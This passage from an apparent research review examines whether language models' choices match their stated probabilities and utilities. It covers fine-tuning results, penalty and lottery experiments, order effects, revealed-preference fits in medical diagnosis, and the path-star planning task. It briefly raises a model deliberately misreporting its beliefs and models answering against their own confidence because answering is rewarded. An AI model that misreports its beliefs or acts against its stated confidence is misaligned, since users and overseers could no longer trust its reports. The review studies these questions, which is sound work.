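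Written reasoning reduced the decision error to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B. The three smaller models still erred on 15% to 50% of decisions, even when the prompt included worked examples. Reasoning improved beliefs much less, and their excess movement ranged from 0.10 to 0.27.

Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the instructions. The prompt for written reasoning included an instruction to work out the expected value of each choice and take the better one. The prompt for direct answers did not, so models answering directly had that rule only in the two ratio framings. Without it, a cautious person might take a sure 100 over a 10% chance of 1,100, although the gamble is worth 110 on average. That choice counts as an error in the study, so the figure of a quarter to a half probably includes some risk aversion as well as failed deduction.

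### What fine-tuning taught

In the training examples, each action followed from the model's own belief. Some examples gave only the answer, and others included a written calculation. The researchers left five subjects and two of the eight framings out of each round of training to see whether the models had learned a procedure or a set of formats. In some rounds the two omitted framings were related, such as betting and trading, so the models saw nothing similar in training. In other rounds, the training included a framing similar to each omitted one.

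The three models that already reasoned well fell below 2% decision error with the written style on framings they had seen. The models had little trouble applying the decision rule to new subjects. With the bare-answer style, error on unseen subjects was within 3 percentage points of error on familiar ones for five of the six models, and the sixth did better on unseen subjects.

New payoff structures were much harder. When training had left out a whole related pair of framings, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves on 16% to 43% of decisions. When they wrote out their calculations, Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse on such framings than before training. The models seem to have learned only part of the procedure. They could carry out the comparison, but they often failed to recognise which numbers in an unfamiliar story were the costs.

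Beliefs followed the opposite pattern. Training on bare answers cut the excess movement in beliefs to between 0.02 and 0.12. Changing the framing added at most 0.02 to it, but changing the subject doubled or tripled it.

A model that gave every event a probability of 0.95 and always acted would score perfectly on both measures, however inaccurate those probabilities were, because 0.95 exceeds the highest threshold. The study also covers only two-way choices and small models, and the researchers switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode to score the reasoning they had asked for. The results are therefore weak evidence about large models that reason at length before answering.

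### When a cost is missing

A model may also fail to notice that the prompt lacks a number needed for the decision. In half of the prompts, Yamin and colleagues replaced the cost of a false positive, the cost of a false negative, or both with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." The model had to say which costs were missing, if any, and choose an action only if none were.

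A model that always replied that nothing was missing would have been right half the time. Before training, models that answered directly were right on only 11% to 43% of prompts, so they must have mislabelled many complete prompts and overlooked gaps in others. Written reasoning and worked examples helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87% accuracy.

Training on short answers raised the figure to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to at least 93% for the other five, the best of which reached 99.7%. Training on written reasoning worked less well, giving 59% to 93%. The models that had learned to spot gaps were mediocre at the decision itself. Those trained on short answers still contradicted their beliefs on 12% to 27% of complete prompts.

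So the researchers split the work between two trained models. The first checked whether the costs were present and passed complete problems to the second, which was trained only to decide. For five of the six models, this gave the best combined accuracy, 88% to 99%. All of the gain over using the first model alone came from having the second make the decision.

The study treats any choice made without knowing both costs as unjustified, which is stricter than decision theory requires. An adviser who does not know the cost of support can estimate it and use the estimate. But if a language model does this without saying so, the user cannot see that the recommendation depends on an invented number.

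### Unequal stakes

Tests on larger models give mixed results, and much depends on whether the two mistakes are equally bad. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports an experiment in which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining to answer earned nothing. At confidence c, the expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so a model should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1, about 0.91 when λ is 10 and about 0.99 when λ is 100.

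The researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100, and the models kept answering almost every question. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, for penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% |
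| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% |

With a penalty of 10, answering at a confidence of 0.67 has an expected loss of 2.63 points. Reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2 less overconfident, but the model kept answering, so more of its answers conflicted with its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

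Bad arithmetic does not easily explain this, because the calculation is simple. The researchers suspect a strong habit of answering, which training and public leaderboards reward. They also acknowledge that a model's real confidence might be higher than its stated confidence, which would make some of the decisions more reasonable than they look.

The contract experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* is compatible with the penalty experiment, even though its models chose consistently with their own estimates of success. Each contract paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, so a risk-neutral model should accept a contract when its estimated chance of success is above 0.5. A model that ignored the stakes and accepted every job it expected to complete would make the same choices. The penalty experiment likewise found fairly consistent decisions at low penalties,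 with a sharp drop on the harder questions from λ = 10. Together, the results suggest that a test with equal stakes can entirely miss a model's failure to weigh payoffs.

A more recent test with unequal stakes produced better results for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The prompts expressed the stakes in three equivalent ways, as a threshold for acting, as penalties for errors or as a bet, with thresholds of 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate the level of belief at which it became more likely to act than not.

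For a model that follows instructions perfectly, this estimate equals the threshold in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest of the three models compared in detail, ahead of Qwen3 32B and the small Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent problems, and often required a higher probability when acting meant placing a bet. The strongest models showed little of these framing effects. The older penalty experiment used mostly cheaper versions of 2025 models, so its results may not hold for the best models of 2026. A habit of answering questions also does not interfere with deciding whether to screen a patient.

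### Lotteries and economics exams

When the prompt states the probabilities as well as the payoffs, a model doesn't have to form its own beliefs about them and can deduce the best choice from the prompt alone. Early benchmarks of this kind were multiple-choice exams. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divided economic rationality into 64 skills, including maximising expected utility, and sorted questions by school grade. An easier expected-utility question compared a sure outcome with an option that had two possible outcomes. A harder one gave both options two possible outcomes, in settings such as job offers or medical devices.

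Of the 14 models tested, those with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing across the whole benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, did excellently on questions up to grade 5 but no better than guessing from grade 9 on, where questions involved choosing a best response to other players. Asking models to explain their reasoning helped, mostly on the easier questions.

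A year later, *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on supply and demand. The early reasoning model o1-preview was best on every skill. Most other large models failed on at least a few, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently miscalculated deadweight loss, the benefit lost when a market trades too little or too much. Models also sometimes answered a simpler question than the one in the prompt. All of these models are now old, so their scores matter less than the finding that the model with the most training in reasoning was the most robust.

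Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found the same division in choices between two lotteries. They tested 20 models on a few base lottery pairs, swapping the order of the options and presenting them as gains or as losses. They compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary player who always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. Order and framing strongly affected conversational models' choices but had almost no effect on those of reasoning models.

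Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain the difference. The mathematics version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose like the reasoning models, but the ordinary version did not. Size also helped, though a smaller reasoning model could come closer to the ideal player than a leading conversational one. The experiment used only three base pairs of lotteries, modelled on classic problems that people get wrong, so it can show a tendency but can't establish an error rate.

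Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to choosing the option with the higher expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain. Ge and colleagues did not control whether a model explained itself before or after naming its choice, and an explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced the choice.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* covers many more gambles, and GPT-5.2's nearly perfect results there are not unusual. The table gives the share of trials in which each model preferred the gamble to a sure option.

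| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |

Risk aversion could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about one in six of the gambles that were worth more on average than the sure option. It cannot explain why models accepted gambles that were worth less on average, since a risk-averse player would always take the sure option instead. GPT-5-nano almost never accepted such a gamble even though it is the smallest GPT-5 model, so size alone does not determine how well a model chooses. GPT-4o-mini accepted them more often than not.

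When a gamble and its alternative have equal expected value, either choice maximises it, so differences in how often a model gambles are not errors. They do show how easily factors other than expected value can affect the choice. In three conditions of one study, GPT-5-nano took between 14% and 44% of such gambles.

### Order and extra options

A model's choice should not depend on the order in which a prompt lists its options, or on the addition of an option that is worse than another in every respect. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested both by having twelve models choose between investments, answering with a single token. The prompt gave each investment's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, but no rule for weighing one against the other. Most choices therefore had no correct answer, but an investment with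 a lower return and a higher risk than another was plainly worse.

The models rejected such investments and ranked the others consistently. But moving an investment to another place in the list changed how strongly a model preferred it, and adding a plainly worse third investment could do the same. Buchanan and Foster observed that these shifts changed a model's choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

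Reordering the options is more likely to change the model's choice when their scores are close. The network gives each option's letter a score before softmax, and the gap between two scores determines the odds between them. A gap of 3 gives the preferred option a probability of 0.95 against one rival. If reordering reduces the gap by 1, the probability falls to 0.88 and greedy decoding still picks the same option. If the gap was only 0.5, the same shift lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.38, and greedy decoding picks the rival.

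*Utility Engineering* also found that order effects grew rarer as models got larger. It suggests that models choose by position because they are indifferent between the options and have to pick one. In support of this, averaging a model's choices over both orders gave utilities that predicted its behaviour better. If the options really are almost equally good, letting position decide does little harm. Confusing the delivery firm's Plan A with Plan B, for example, would lose one point.

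But two scores can also be close because the network has failed to work out which plan is better. Then position may decide a high-stakes choice. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tests models that must answer in one forward pass, and measures how often shuffling the options changes the answer. This flip rate grew with the number of options, because the models became less certain. Order mostly decided among the few options that a model ranked highest when it judged each one alone.

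*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) placed the correct answer at different positions in lists of increasing length. As the lists grew, the models' choices depended less on where the correct answer was and shifted towards the options near the top. It also numbered the options in reverse, so that the first had the highest number. The models still favoured the top of the list, which rules out a simple bias towards low numbers.

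These were questions with a correct answer, not plans with probabilities and payoffs. Most tests that state payoffs offer two options, and few combine stated payoffs with a long list of options. It is therefore still largely a guess how reliably a current reasoning model would pick the best of fifty plans with stated utilities. A model that calculates and writes down every plan's total should be less affected by the order of the plans than one that answers in a single pass.

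### Controls for a good test

The delivery firm's problem is a reasonable starting point because the common shortcuts give wrong answers. Considering only the case where the road is open gives A. Considering only the worst outcomes gives B, and so does averaging the two payoffs without weighting them by their probabilities. If the probability were 0.76, the test would be much weaker, because a model could find the right plan by considering only the open road.

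The prompt should also state the decision rule, or say that the numbers are utilities to maximise on average. Otherwise a tester cannot tell caution from error, as in the example of the flat fee of 100. If the model has to supply the probability itself, the tester needs to ask for it both without the payoffs and alongside the decision, and repeat the question to measure how much the answers vary. The payoffs should change while the evidence stays the same, so that the probability needed to justify acting is above one half in some cases and below it in others.

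A tester can run all six possible orders of three plans. Changing the labels separately from the positions shows which of the two affects the model's choice. Adding a dominated Plan D should not change that choice. Lists of ten or fifty plans would show whether accuracy falls as the number of options grows.

Tests also need to vary the gap between the best plan and the runner-up. A test full of near-ties makes a model look unreliable even if its mistakes lose little expected utility, while a test without any hides the model's sensitivity to order. Reporting the expected utility lost, along with the share of wrong choices, partly solves this problem. Picking A over C loses 4 points, while picking the dominated Plan D, whose expected utility is 36.5, loses 22.5.

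On multiple-choice questions in *STEER-ME*, models frequently worked backwards from the answer choices instead of solving the problem. A test of choosing among plans has to list the plans in the prompt, but the tester can also ask for each plan's expected utility and check the totals. The model should calculate these before it chooses. Testing the multiplications and the final comparison separately would show which step fails.

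New numbers guard against memorised answers. The fine-tuning results showed that new payoff structures are a harder test than new subjects. Some prompts should lack a payoff, but enough should be complete that a model cannot score well by always answering that information is missing. Testers should report how much reasoning the model was allowed to do, since the same model may contradict itself in a third of its direct answers but in one of twenty after writing out the calculation.

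## Tests that infer beliefs and utilities from choices

People often ask for a decision without stating the payoffs. A doctor might describe a patient and ask a model whether to diagnose heart disease, without saying how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If the model puts the probability of disease at 0.2 and rules it out, that is the right choice for anyone who considers a missed case less than four times as bad as a false alarm, so we can't call it a mistake in deduction.

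A series of choices reveals more than a single one, because a tester can check whether any utility function would make the model's actions consistent with its stated beliefs. For example, if the model diagnoses disease in patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.1, but rules it out in patients to whom it gives 0.4, no pair of positive penalties for false positives and false negatives would justify both choices. Economists call utilities inferred from choices "revealed preferences".

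The utility function has to stay the same from case to case, or every model would pass the test. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences would rationalise any behaviour. For example, a utility function that gave 1 to whatever the model did for each patient and 0 to everything else would make every choice optimal.

### Choices with noise

A model that samples its answers may choose differently when someone asks the same question twice, whereas a strict maximiser would pick the delivery firm's Plan C every time. Economists who study human choices have the same problem, and their usual answer is the random utility model. It adds a random amount to the expected utility of each action, and the decision-maker takes the action with the largest total:

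total(a) = EU(a) + ε(a)

The random part, ε, covers whatever the observer can't see, such as a passing influence on how attractive an option looks. With one common assumption about how ε varies, the choice probabilities are:

P(a) = exp(EU(a)/β) / Σ exp(EU(b)/β)

This is the softmax function again, and β is the amount of noise. With expected utilities of 55, 54 and 59 and β = 5, the decision-maker picks C 55% of the time, A 25% and B 20%. With β = 1, it picks C 98% of the time.

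Random variation alone therefore does not refute utility maximisation. The utility model predicts that choices will change often when two options are nearly equal and rarely when one is much better. Evidence against it would include a language model choosing an option less often as that option becomes more valuable.

A single problem can't test the formula, because the formula can fit any set of choice probabilities. If a model picks A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, the logarithms of those shares will serve as "expected utilities". The formula becomes testable when the same utilities have to fit choices made under many different beliefs.

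Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use a broader class of near-rational decision-makers. It includes one that trades expected utility against staying close to a default policy, as many post-training methods do:

P(a) is proportional to default(a) × exp(EU(a)/β)

Suppose a decision-maker picks A 60% of the time by default, and B and C 20% each. With β = 5, it picks A about half the time and C, the best plan, only 37%. It counts as near-rational even though it picks A most often, so a model could pass a test for this kind of rationality and still choose badly.

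### Diagnoses and stated probabilities

The study used four diagnosis tasks. Two drew on real patient records, for structural heart disease and diabetes, and two on probability networks that a pediatrics expert had built for fever and crying. For each of 200 cases per task, the model gave a probability of illness in one conversation and, in another, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

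If the stated probability is the model's real belief, it should contain everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its action. Once an observer knows the probability, learning the action should not improve a forecast of the illness:

P(ill | stated probability, action) = P(ill | stated probability)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses illness in 40 of the patients, and 16 of those are ill. Of the 60 it doesn't diagnose, 14 are ill. The illness rate is 40% among the patients it diagnosed and 23% among the rest, so its diagnoses reflect some knowledge that its stated probability left out.

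All 16 combinations of model and task failed this information test. To see how much that mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict illness from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced squared error, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Reduction in error from adding the action |
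|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The averages for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning could be zero, given their margins of error. The improvement was clear in eight of the 16 combinations, including all four on heart disease.

Small failures of this kind may not be serious. A model that rounds both 0.28 and 0.32 to 0.3, then diagnoses only the second patient, would fail the test even if it chose perfectly. Sampling could also cause failures, since the probability and the action come from separate conversations and each may be a noisy expression of the same belief.

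The study also tested whether actions move in one direction as the stated probability rises. With three possible actions, this takes a weighted sum. Let d(a) be how much better action a is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy:

index(p) = Σ P(a | p) × d(a)

Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing illness, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling illness out. If a model states a probability of 0.2 and diagnoses illness 10% of the time, defers 30% and rules it out 60%, its index is 0.25. If it states a probability of 0.6 and diagnoses illness 50% of the time, defers 30% and rules it out 20%, its index is 0.65. A near-rational decision-maker's index never falls as p rises.

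The researchers did not know a model's values of d, so they searched for any values that would make the index rise across five groups of cases, sorted by stated probability. Nine of the 16 combinations of model and task clearly passed, and six were consistent with an index that never fell but stayed flat in places. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition, by a small amount. GPT-5 at high reasoning had no significant violation on any task.

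This test is easy to pass because it allows any utilities. A model that diagnosed illness only in patients to whom it assigned a low probability of illness would pass, because its choices fit a decision-maker who wants wrong diagnoses.

Yamin and colleagues prove that no test using only stated beliefs, actions and outcomes can rule out more than these two tests do together, unless it assumes something about the utilities. If a model passes both, some near-rational decision-maker who really held the stated beliefs would behave exactly as it does. The model could still be misreporting its beliefs on purpose.

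They also tested the beliefs separately from the actions. A belief about a patient should not depend on the purpose of the question, so they asked for the probability again and told the model it would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the answers differed about as much as they did when they repeated the original question. Llama's differed much more.

Beliefs should also average correctly over any further fact z that might come to light:

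P(ill | evidence) = Σ P(z | evidence) × P(ill | evidence, z)

For the delivery firm, suppose the probability of snow is 0.4, and the probability that the road will be open is 0.4 if it snows and 0.9 if it doesn't. The overall probability that the road will be open must then be 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.7. The language models' errors on this test were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true frequencies. No language model was best throughout, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here.

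### The costs behind the choices

From a model's beliefs and actions, a tester can also estimate the penalty that the model implicitly assigns to each kind of error. A model that starts diagnosing illness at a probability of 0.2 behaves as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. If the choices are noisy, the tester looks for the penalties that make the observed choices most probable under the softmax formula. As with stated penalties, only the ratios matter.

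Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this method to the same models and medical conditions. They estimated the penalty each model placed on a false alarm, a missed case and deferring, then counted how many decisions were optimal given those penalties and the model's beliefs. They also asked each model what penalties it was using.

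| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, model's own probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Models' own ratings of how bad each error would be predicted their choices poorly. At minimal reasoning, GPT-5's ratings predicted fewer than a third of its decisions, which is worse than guessing at random among the three actions. Models often rated a missed case as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their choices implied.

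The fitted costs did much better, partly because models in some settings deferred almost every time when the prompt contained no probability. If the cost of deferring is close to zero, deferring is nearly always optimal, so a model that always deferred would score 100% without weighing anything. The study also calculates the score on the same decisions it used to fit the costs, which makes a good match easier.

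When the prompt included a probability, models deferred less and their choices became more consistent. With that prompt, every choice GPT-5 made at high reasoning fit a single set of utilities for each task. Some of the inconsistency without a stated probability may therefore come from beliefs that varied between conversations rather than from a failure to compare the actions.

The added probability also changed the utilities implied by the models' choices. The models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to the two kinds of error. In decision theory, learning that a patient's risk is 0.3 does not change how bad a missed diagnosis would be. When the researchers assumed that a true probability would change only a model's beliefs, their predictions of how much it would help had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they let the utilities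 change too.

Stating the desired costs in the prompt worked better. The fitted ratios usually moved towards those costs, but some stopped short, some overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way. GPT-5 at high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the target.

This ambiguity is a reason to give models their utilities in advance. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, using tasks whose correct probabilities are known.

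### A utility curve for contracts

The contract decisions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* also allowed the researchers to draw a whole utility curve for each model. They offered 512 sequences of nine contracts, each of which could gain or lose the model $1. For every level of accumulated profit w, the researchers found the threshold p that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. At that threshold, a rational decision-maker is indifferent between accepting and declining:

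p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the rest of the curve. With a threshold of 0.6 at every level, u(−1) is −1.5 and u(2) is about 1.67. Losing a dollar from $0 then lowers utility 1.5 times as much as gaining one raises it, which is risk aversion.

The study concludes that the decisions were approximately rational, for two reasons: the models kept closely to their thresholds, and all the fitted curves rose with profit. But the rising curves add no evidence. Rearranging the equation gives:

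u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

For any threshold between 0 and 1, the fraction is positive, so if one extra dollar raises utility, every extra dollar does. The conclusion therefore depends only on how closely the models' choices followed their thresholds.

The design made that fairly easy. A model gave its chance of success and then its decision in one short reply, so the number was already in the text when the model chose. A model that accepted 95% of contracts would also match a very low threshold at least 95% of the time.

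All the models were risk averse, although the prompt told them to maximise profit. The prompt also told them to decline any contract they were not confident about, which may explain some of their caution.

### Betting against one's own forecast

Models look much less consistent when they state a belief in one prompt and act on it in another. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models the market's probability and asked them to place bets that would maximise a stated utility function.

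If a model believes an event has probability p and the market's probability m is lower, it should bet on the event. To maximise expected money, it should stake everything it has. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake this fraction:

(p − m)/(1 − m)

With p = 0.6 and m = 0.5, that is 20%. Most of the models could bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin toss. On the real questions, with logarithmic utility, most of them ended up further from their optimal bets than if they had never bet.

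Choosing the size of a bet is harder than choosing a side, so the researchers also checked whether each model simply chose the side its stated belief favoured. No model did so more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. The errors were not random, since a model's choices of side under the two utility functions were about 85–90% correlated.

One possible cause is a habit of betting on the more likely outcome. If a model believes an event has probability 0.7 and the market's probability is 0.8, the better bet is against the event, even though it will probably happen. The market's probability is also evidence, because the prompt described the market as fair. A model that replaced its own 0.7 with the market's 0.8 would have no reason to prefer either side. The experiment does not show whether the model changed its belief or deduced the wrong bet from its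 original one.

Confidence did guide another kind of action. When a user told the models their answers were wrong, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly kept their more confident answers and gave up the less confident ones. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means confidence always predicts whether a model keeps its answer, they averaged 0.84 and 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

### One belief behind many answers

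A single stated probability may be a poor measure of a belief that is otherwise consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* therefore infers a hidden belief z for each case from many answers. Each model answered 16 prompts per case: three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. For a decision, the formula is:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

α and β together set the model's threshold for acting, and a larger β makes the switch at that threshold sharper. An exact maximiser would switch at a single point.

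If one belief underlies all of a model's answers, some of the answers should predict the rest. For the most capable models, forecasts based on the inferred belief ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Inferring a second hidden number in addition to the belief did not noticeably improve the forecasts. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power, which suggests that asking for a probability is a reasonable way to measure their beliefs.

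The formula also worked for the strongest models on subjects and framings that the researchers had not used to fit it. Weaker models needed a separate fit for each setting.

Beliefs still varied between conversations. The researchers had two models reason about a case several times, and repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model may therefore act consistently on a belief within one conversation and hold a different belief about the same case in another.

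### Preferences that depend on wording

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, compares outcomes directly instead of actions with uncertain results. One of its comparisons is between a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse. It fits a random utility model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ converts a distance into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both σ are 0.5, the model prefers x 92% of the time. If both σ are 2, it prefers x only 64% of the time. Larger models had smaller variances and more coherent preferences, which the paper presents as evidence that they have utility functions.

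Critics object that such preferences often flip when the prompt is reworded. Nottingham, who calls them "weak" (Daniel Paleka's term), spent a year trying to extract language models' utility functions and came to doubt that such functions describe the models usefully. Part of the argument is that models' outputs are random, but a random utility model already allows for randomness.

The point about wording is more serious because a user sees only one wording, and its effect may be the same every time. Defenders of *Utility Engineering* explain order effects by indifference and also treat the order of the options as another source of variance. But suppose a model picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 10% when it comes second. The average of 50% looks like indifference, yet it predicts neither result. A tester could improve A slightly and ask again in both orders. If A has to become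 much better before the model picks it in second place, position is affecting the choice about as much as a real difference in value would.

Some of this instability comes from the format of the questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 models and found that forcing a choice between two options mixes real preferences with effects of the format. Letting models say they were neutral or decline to answer removed weak signals and made their stated values agree better with their choices. Similarly, *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) attributes a bias in moral verdicts to how the answers are presented rather than to changes in moral judgment.

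Inconsistent answers to a question repeated in the same words are now a lesser problem. According to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), frontier models rarely contradict themselves in ways that ambiguity or indifference can't explain, though models given narrow extra training often do. This is evidence against large random swings in the best models' answers, but it doesn't cover reworded questions.

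Even stable preferences affect some behaviours more than others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that five models gave donation advice in line with their preferences. On question-answering tasks, two models were slightly more accurate when the task favoured an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no effect. Preferences had no significant effect on longer agentic tasks.

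### A fitted utility and a calculation

A utility function can predict a model's choices even if the model doesn't use it to choose. The delivery firm's best plan changes from B to C at a probability of 0.6, and from C to A at 0.75. A model that had memorised these two cut-offs would make the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser without multiplying probabilities by utilities. In any test that varied only the probability, the firm's utilities would fit the model's choices perfectly.

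Imitation could produce the same result. If the doctors whose notes a model learned from treated a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, a model that predicted their diagnoses would start diagnosing the disease at a probability of about 0.2. The fitted cost ratio would be 4, but it would describe the doctors' priorities. The forum post *Do LLMs have stable preferences* similarly warns that a model's answers may come from algorithms that have nothing to do with preferences as people understand them.

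The researchers who fit these models mostly accept this limit. Yamin and colleagues say their method describes observable behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* grants that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

Changing the payoffs would show whether a model relies on memorised cut-offs. If Plan C's utility on a closed road rose from 10 to 30, C would become the best plan for any probability between one third and 0.8. A model that still used the old cut-offs would wrongly choose B at 0.5 and A at 0.78. The diagnosis studies mostly did not state the costs, so this check was not possible on most of their data.

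*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* varied the payoffs in its prompts, and the strongest models adjusted their choices, which is evidence against fixed cut-offs. But with only two actions, a model can convert the payoffs into one threshold and compare its belief with it. Choosing among three plans can require several thresholds, and a single probability cannot describe a belief about more than two states of the world. So a model that handles the two-action problem well may still lack a method for the firm's choice.

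## Choosing among plans of many steps

So far, the delivery firm has picked a plan for one day. If it plans several days at once, each day is a step, and with b choices at each of d steps there are b^d possible plans. Three choices a day make 243 plans for five days and 59,049 for ten. The best plan is still the one with the highest expected utility, but listing every plan soon becomes impractical.

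The firm also has to consider later steps when it chooses its first one. Suppose it can pay 5 to have a driver check the mountain road before it picks a plan. It would then take Plan A if the road is open and Plan B if it is closed. The expected utility of checking first is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 − 5 = 77, compared with 59 for choosing Plan C immediately. But if the firm judged each step only by its own payoff, sending the driver would be a bad first step, because it costs 5 and earns nothing.

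The standard way to find such a plan is to work backwards. One finds the best final choice in each possible situation, then uses those values to score the choices before it:

value of a step = payoff now + expected value of the best continuation

When many plans lead to the same situations, this takes far less work than listing every plan. If a ten-day problem has five possible situations each morning and three choices in each, the firm needs to score only 5 × 3 × 10 = 150 combinations of situation, choice and day.

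A language model writes a plan in order, so unless it reasons first, it commits to the first step before writing the later ones. It can still choose well if its probabilities for the first step reflect what comes afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether next-token training produces such probabilities.

### The path-star task

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a very small planning problem that next-token training failed to teach. In this problem, called the path-star task, a graph has several arms leading away from a start node, and each arm is a chain of numbered nodes. The model receives all the links in random order, the start node, and the node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path between those two nodes.

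*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives an example of a graph with twelve arms. The start node is 29, the target is 2, and the correct path is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. The only decision is which of the twelve neighbours of 29 to write first, because after that each node has only one link onwards. One can find the right neighbour by working backwards from the target, since 59 leads to 2, 6 leads to 59, and 12 leads to 6.

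During training, the model's input includes the true path up to each position. When the model has to predict 59, the input already contains 29, 12 and 6, so the model only needs to find the link that starts at 6. The same lookup works for every node after the first choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people.

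Once the model has learned this lookup, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to search backward. Only the first choice does, and that signal proved too weak. The trained models gave about equal probability to each neighbour of the start node, so with D arms they picked the right one about one time in D. With twelve arms that is 8%, even though such a model can predict all the other nodes perfectly during training. More data would not help, because the lookup fits any number of examples. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that a wrong first node can lead to a cascade of further errors when the model writes without the true path to guide it.

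According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan offered the path-star task as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. They conjectured that the same problem would arise in more complex planning. They gave story writing as an example but did not test it.

### Easier versions of the same search

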